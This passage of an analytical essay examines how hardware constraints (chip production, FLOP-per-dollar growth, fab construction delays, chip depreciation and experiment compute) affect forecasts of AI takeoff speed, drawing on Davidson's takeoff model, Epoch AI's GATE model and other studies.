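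The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. If research tripled overnight with no duplicated effort, FLOP per dollar would still grow faster than the original 26% unless r fell from 5.2 to about 1.7. If the tripled budget bought only 1.7 times as much useful research, that threshold would be about 3.1. Davidson's lowest estimate of r, for 2008 to 2018, was 4.3, so a large increase in research would probably still speed up chip progress for some years. An r of 5.2 is a reasonable estimate for modest increases in research over the next few years, but little more than a guess for a tenfold increase or for chips that no fab can yet make.

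## What hardware delays do to forecasts of takeoff speed

A forecast of takeoff speed depends on how much more computing power AI requires at the end of a takeoff than at the start, and on how quickly developers can get it. Hardware delays affect the second.

Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* defines takeoff as the period between when AI could readily do 20% of human cognitive work and when it could do all of it. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. He measures the gap in effective compute, which combines hardware and software gains, and his best guess is that training the later system takes 10,000 times as much as training the earlier one.

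The size of this gap is one of the least certain numbers in Davidson's forecast. Extrapolating language models' scores on different tests suggested a gap of about five orders of magnitude, while comparing people with different brain sizes suggested two or three. He wouldn't be surprised by a gap of one or eight.

### Adding up the growth rates

The effective compute of the largest training run can grow in four ways. The world can make more chips, the developer can use a larger share of them, each dollar can buy more FLOP, or the software can improve. Continuous growth rates add, so

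growth in effective training compute = growth in chip production + growth in the share of chips used for the largest run + growth in FLOP per dollar + growth in software efficiency

A gap of four orders of magnitude is a factor of e^9.21, so the time to cross it is 9.21 divided by the total growth rate. The table gives Davidson's values for the period after "wake up". They include only human investment, with no help from AI.

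| Source of growth | Continuous rate |
|---|---|
| Chip production | 22% |
| Share of chips used for the largest run | 75% |
| FLOP per dollar | 26% |
| Software efficiency | 31% |
| Total | 154% |

At 154%, developers cross the gap in about 6.0 years. The 26% growth rate comes from the earlier example, in which cumulative research grows at 5% a year and r is 5.2. Davidson put recent growth at about 25%. Replacing the 26% with the 40% that Epoch AI measured for AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 would shorten the crossing to 5.5 years.

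If chip research were already running at full speed, FLOP per dollar would grow by 88% a year and crossing the gap would take about 4.3 years. But cumulative research would take more than a decade to reach that pace. The next table uses the same example to show how much of the gain could arrive in time.

| Spending on chip research | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Time to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|
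| Keeps growing at 5% a year | 26% | 6.0 years |
| Grows at 17% a year from the start of the takeoff | Rises from 26% to 46% | 5.6 years |
| Triples at the start, then grows at 5% a year | Jumps to 78%, then falls to 55% | 4.8 years |
| Has already grown at 17% a year for decades | 88% | 4.3 years |

Faster-growing budgets save only about four months. Immediately tripling research saves more than a year, but only if the industry can find enough engineers and they don't duplicate each other's work.

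Almost half of the total growth comes from using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run, and that share can only rise so far. Davidson expects it to have room to grow by one to three orders of magnitude when the takeoff starts. At 75% a year, each order of magnitude takes about three years, so room for two would last the whole six-year takeoff. With room for only one, annual growth would drop from 154% to 79% after three years, and crossing the gap would take 8.7 years. Running out of existing chips to use could therefore delay the takeoff more than slow chip research does.

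Davidson's 75% is also very uncertain. Elsewhere in the report he guesses 110% and considers anything from 55% to 450% conceivable, because nobody knows how long engineers would need to make so many chips work together on one run.

### When AI starts to help

The six-year estimate becomes too long once AI does much of the work itself. Davidson estimates when AI's contribution would overtake that of rising human investment. In the simplest version of his model, AI makes the effort going into chip research grow at

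0.7 × f × g

where f is the share of cognitive tasks that AI has automated and g is the growth rate of effective compute. The 0.7 is there because he assumes that physical equipment accounts for the other 30% of chip research. If g is 100%, AI adds more growth than the 17% from human investment once it has automated about a quarter of the tasks.

Chip production takes longer to benefit from AI automation. Davidson gives physical capital half the weight in chip production and starts from a faster human growth rate of 22%, so AI has to automate about 45% of tasks before it contributes more than humans do. Both thresholds would be higher if the remaining human tasks slowed down the automated ones.

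Davidson expects that by the time AI can do all cognitive work, FLOP per dollar will in principle double within months. Multiplying r by 0.7 gives about 3.6, well above 1, the point at which chip research would start to accelerate itself. But a better design adds no computing power until a fab manufactures the chips. He therefore thinks that whether returns are high enough matters less for hardware than for software.

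### The one-year delay for new chips

Davidson's model represents this wait as a one-year delay between designing a better chip and starting to manufacture it. The year doesn't include the time needed to replace existing chips. After production starts, the new chips still take months or years to provide a large share of the world's computing power.

Davidson's one-year delay looks short next to the three to five years TSMC needs to build a fab and bring it to full output. A critic asked whether the delay should be much longer when toolmakers such as ASML have to build new factories first. Davidson agreed that it could be, but replied that one year is an average over improvements that need a new fab and improvements that don't. He added that longer delays would make software more important relative to hardware.

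The average delay is reasonable, but the gains would arrive unevenly. If three quarters of improvements took three months to reach a fab and the rest took three and a quarter years, the average would be one year. Computing power would start to rise after three months, but the improvements that needed new fabs would arrive too late to affect a short takeoff.

In a takeoff of several years, the exact length of the delay matters little. If chip research triples at the start, for example, the gap takes 4.8 years. Delaying the effect of the extra research by one year raises that to just under five years, and a three-year delay raises it to 5.3. Meanwhile, the other sources of growth continue, and chips already in development keep arriving.

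### What happens when capacity runs short

Davidson's formula assumes chip production grows at a steady rate. Two newer models represent shortages more directly. In one, buyers who want more chips pay more, and in the other they have to wait.

*GATE* assumes that the price of computing power rises steeply as buyers try to expand faster. It also separates better software, which improves every chip in use, from better hardware, which improves only new chips. This difference matters in a short takeoff. Suppose developers have 100 units of computing power, lose 30 to wear and obsolescence each year, and buy 60. They end the year with 130. If the new chips were twice as good, they would end it with 190, or 46% more. If software became twice as efficient instead, the original 130 units would do the work of 260.

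GATE also includes a physical ceiling on computing, based on the heat that computers give off. Epoch AI sets it by assuming the most efficient chips of today's type and 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. The ceiling is so high that it barely affects the early part of a takeoff. Rising costs don't prevent very fast growth either, since world output doubles within five years under the default assumptions.

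But GATE probably makes hardware too quick to respond. In its basic version, a single planner chooses all investment for the good of society and knows in advance how AI will develop. Such a planner would have ordered fabs before the AI boom began, whereas TSMC had to guess future demand and spent years deciding how much to build. Epoch AI offers an optional setting in which investors are uncertain about AI, and expects this to reduce investment.

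Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes developers wait. His model has two parts: a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, and a separate limit on how much AI the available hardware can run. He describes the loop with a *reproduction number*, much like the one for an infectious disease:

R = χa / σ

Here *a* measures how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of AI research, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if R is above 1, and the effect fades if R is below 1.

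Adding researchers or chips makes progress faster but, in the basic model, doesn't change R. There is also a limit to how much speed they can add. However much research a developer does, the effect of an improvement can't grow faster than a rate of

ln R / τ

where τ (tau) is the length of a development cycle. With an R of 1.5 and a cycle of six months, the effect doubles in about ten months at best. With a three-year cycle, closer to the time needed to build a fab, it takes more than five years. A hardware loop can therefore be self-sustaining and still be too slow to matter in a short takeoff.

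Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI with broad competence across many valuable tasks. He also assumes that available computing power grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year. In the scenario he tests, getting from AGI to superintelligence would take 11.8 years if software were the only limit. The table shows the delays that result from these assumptions as he varies how much hardware exists when the software for AGI is ready.

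| Hardware available, compared with what AGI needs | Delay to AGI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times as much | None | None |
| Twice as much | None | 3.8 years |
| Three quarters as much | 1.2 years | 7.7 years |

Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not as forecasts. His 25% is also low. If chip production grew at 22% and FLOP per dollar at 26%, computing power would grow at 48%. A developer that started with twice the computing power needed for AGI would then have enough for superintelligence after about eight years, before the software was ready.

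The hardware limit matters much more when software improves quickly. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software gets from AGI to superintelligence in less than six months. If superintelligence still needed 100 times as much computing power, the same developer would have to wait about eight years, even at 48% growth. The forecast therefore depends mainly on the factor of 100, which is supposed to include any savings from better software. If the new software ran on the same chips as the old, the developer would not have to wait.

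### Whether software research needs more chips

A weakness in the argument for a takeoff on existing chips is that AIs doing research need chips to test their ideas as well as to think, and the number of chips is fixed.

Without that second need, software progress could be extremely fast. In one example, Davidson assumes that by the time AI can do all cognitive work, doubling software efficiency takes 4 million years of human research. A developer with 100 million AI researchers could do that much work within a month. He notes that limits on experiments become important at such speeds and that his simulations omit them.

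AI companies use a lot of computing power for research. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development the year before, and that most of it went to experiments and other research rather than the final training runs of models it released. This spending shows that experiments are valuable, but it doesn't show that researchers would be stuck without more of them. A company with few researchers and plenty of chips would use chips generously.

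If experiments really are essential, they set a ceiling on how much extra thinking can achieve. Davidson gives an example from his model of the whole economy: with a fixed amount of physical capital and technology, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold. If software research worked the same way, the maximum speed-up on existing chips would be

1 / s²

where s is the weight of experiments in research today. If experiments and thinking had equal weight, an unlimited number of AI researchers would make progress four times faster. If experiments had a weight of 30%, the maximum would be about 11 times.

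Those who expect a takeoff on existing chips can reply that AI researchers would get more from each experiment. They could choose tests more carefully, find bugs before a run starts, and stop unpromising runs early. Better algorithms would also reduce the compute needed to train a model of any given ability, so the same chips could run more tests on it.

That last reply works only if small experiments are enough to test new ideas. Some methods help small models but fail on large ones, so developers may have to test ideas on a model close in size to their leading one. Such a test uses a large share of the company's chips, however clever the researchers are.

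The best direct evidence on whether researchers can replace computing power comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers can replace computing power, which would allow a takeoff on existing chips. In a second model, which assumes that experiments must grow along with leading models, neither can make up for a shortage of the other. Ten years of data on four companies is too little to show which model is right.

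Newer figures don't settle the question either. AI does a growing share of Anthropic's research by itself, but the leading companies have been adding chips as well as AI workers. A better test would be a company whose AI workforce grew tenfold while its supply of research chips stayed the same. If its algorithms then improved several times faster than before, the argument that takeoff must wait for fabs would be much weaker.

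On present evidence, AI could probably speed up software research a good deal on existing chips, but a hundredfold speedup is much less certain. Burtsev leaves this effect out of his hardware calculation, though he notes that more computing power could also strengthen the feedback loop or shorten its cycles. If it does, a chip shortage would slow software research as well as limit the amount of AI that developers can run.

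### How the answer changes with the length of the takeoff

Whether a new fab is irrelevant or decisive depends on how long the takeoff lasts. Suppose that on the first day of a takeoff, chipmakers start building extra fabs and chip research triples. The fabs take four years to reach full output, and chip production then grows at 40% a year instead of 22%. The extra research begins to improve new chips after one year.

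| Length of takeoff | Chip output, compared with no extra fabs | FLOP per dollar, compared with no extra research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | No change | No change |
| 3 years | No change | 2.5 times |
| 5 years | 1.2 times | 5 times |
| 10 years | 2.9 times | 17 times |

In a one-year takeoff, neither the fabs nor the research adds anything. Over ten years, they multiply the industry's annual output of computing power by almost 50, with most of the gain coming in the last five years.

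The figures for FLOP per dollar err on the high side, because they assume none of the extra research is wasted. The last one, a 17-fold gain, is almost certainly too high. FLOP per dollar would have risen about 13-fold in ten years anyway, and the extra gain would take it past the hundredfold improvement that Davidson and colleagues think today's type of chip allows. The installed stock would also lag behind yearly output. Even so, hardware could easily contribute more than software to a ten-year takeoff, especially if software hit its own limits after a few years.

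For a takeoff before 2030, most of the relevant fabs already exist or are under construction. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues describes it as plausible that by 2030 AI progress will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. It lists shortages of data or energy as possible causes of a slowdown, and AI speeding up AI research as a possible cause of acceleration. A dramatic acceleration would depend least on new fabs, because there would be no time to build them.

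### Chips built before the takeoff

Slow chip production doesn't rule out a fast takeoff if developers already have a large stock of chips. The *Takeoff speeds report* includes an estimate, from about 2022, that the world's chips could do between 2 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^29 operations in a year. Davidson thinks one training run could realistically use a tenth of that, for instance by taking 30% of the world's computing power for four months. The largest publicly known run at the time had used about 2 × 10^24 operations, so training runs could have grown by three to four orders of magnitude without any new chips.

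Davidson expected the room to enlarge the largest training run by using a greater share of chips to shrink to one or two orders of magnitude by 2030, because spending on the largest run would grow about 400-fold while total computing power grew about fivefold. But even two orders of magnitude could be enough for a very fast takeoff if the gap developers had to cross were small. He imagines one company buying most of NVIDIA's or TSMC's output for a year and making its largest training run 100 times bigger. If the share of chips grew at 450% a year, the top of his range, developers could cross a gap of two orders of magnitude in about ten months.

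Developers could therefore make such a jump less likely by doing very large training runs now, while AI is still too weak to start a takeoff, because that would leave them less room to scale up later. Davidson doesn't conclude that they should, since larger runs might also alert governments and investors to AI's potential and bring the whole process forward by many years.

A large stock of chips also lets developers run more AI researchers as soon as they have a system good enough to do the work. If two worlds develop the same system on the same day, one with 10 million chips and the other with 100 million, the second can run ten times as many AI researchers immediately. The starting stock matters more when chip production is slow to expand. If the first world's stock grew at 22% a year, it would need more than ten years to reach 100 million chips.

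Most of these chips would be used for other work when the takeoff began, but their owners could reassign them quickly. If a company uses half of its chips to serve customers, as in 80,000 Hours' account, it could double its computing power for research by reassigning those chips, without buying more. It would lose the revenue from those customers, so it would probably switch only some of the chips unless it expected the research to be worth far more.

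Chips don't stay useful for long, however. At the 30% yearly depreciation that Epoch AI assumes in *GATE*, half of a stock of chips is gone after a little over two years. The data centres that companies are filling with chips in 2026 could make a takeoff in 2028 much faster, but would do little for one in 2035 unless the companies kept replacing them.
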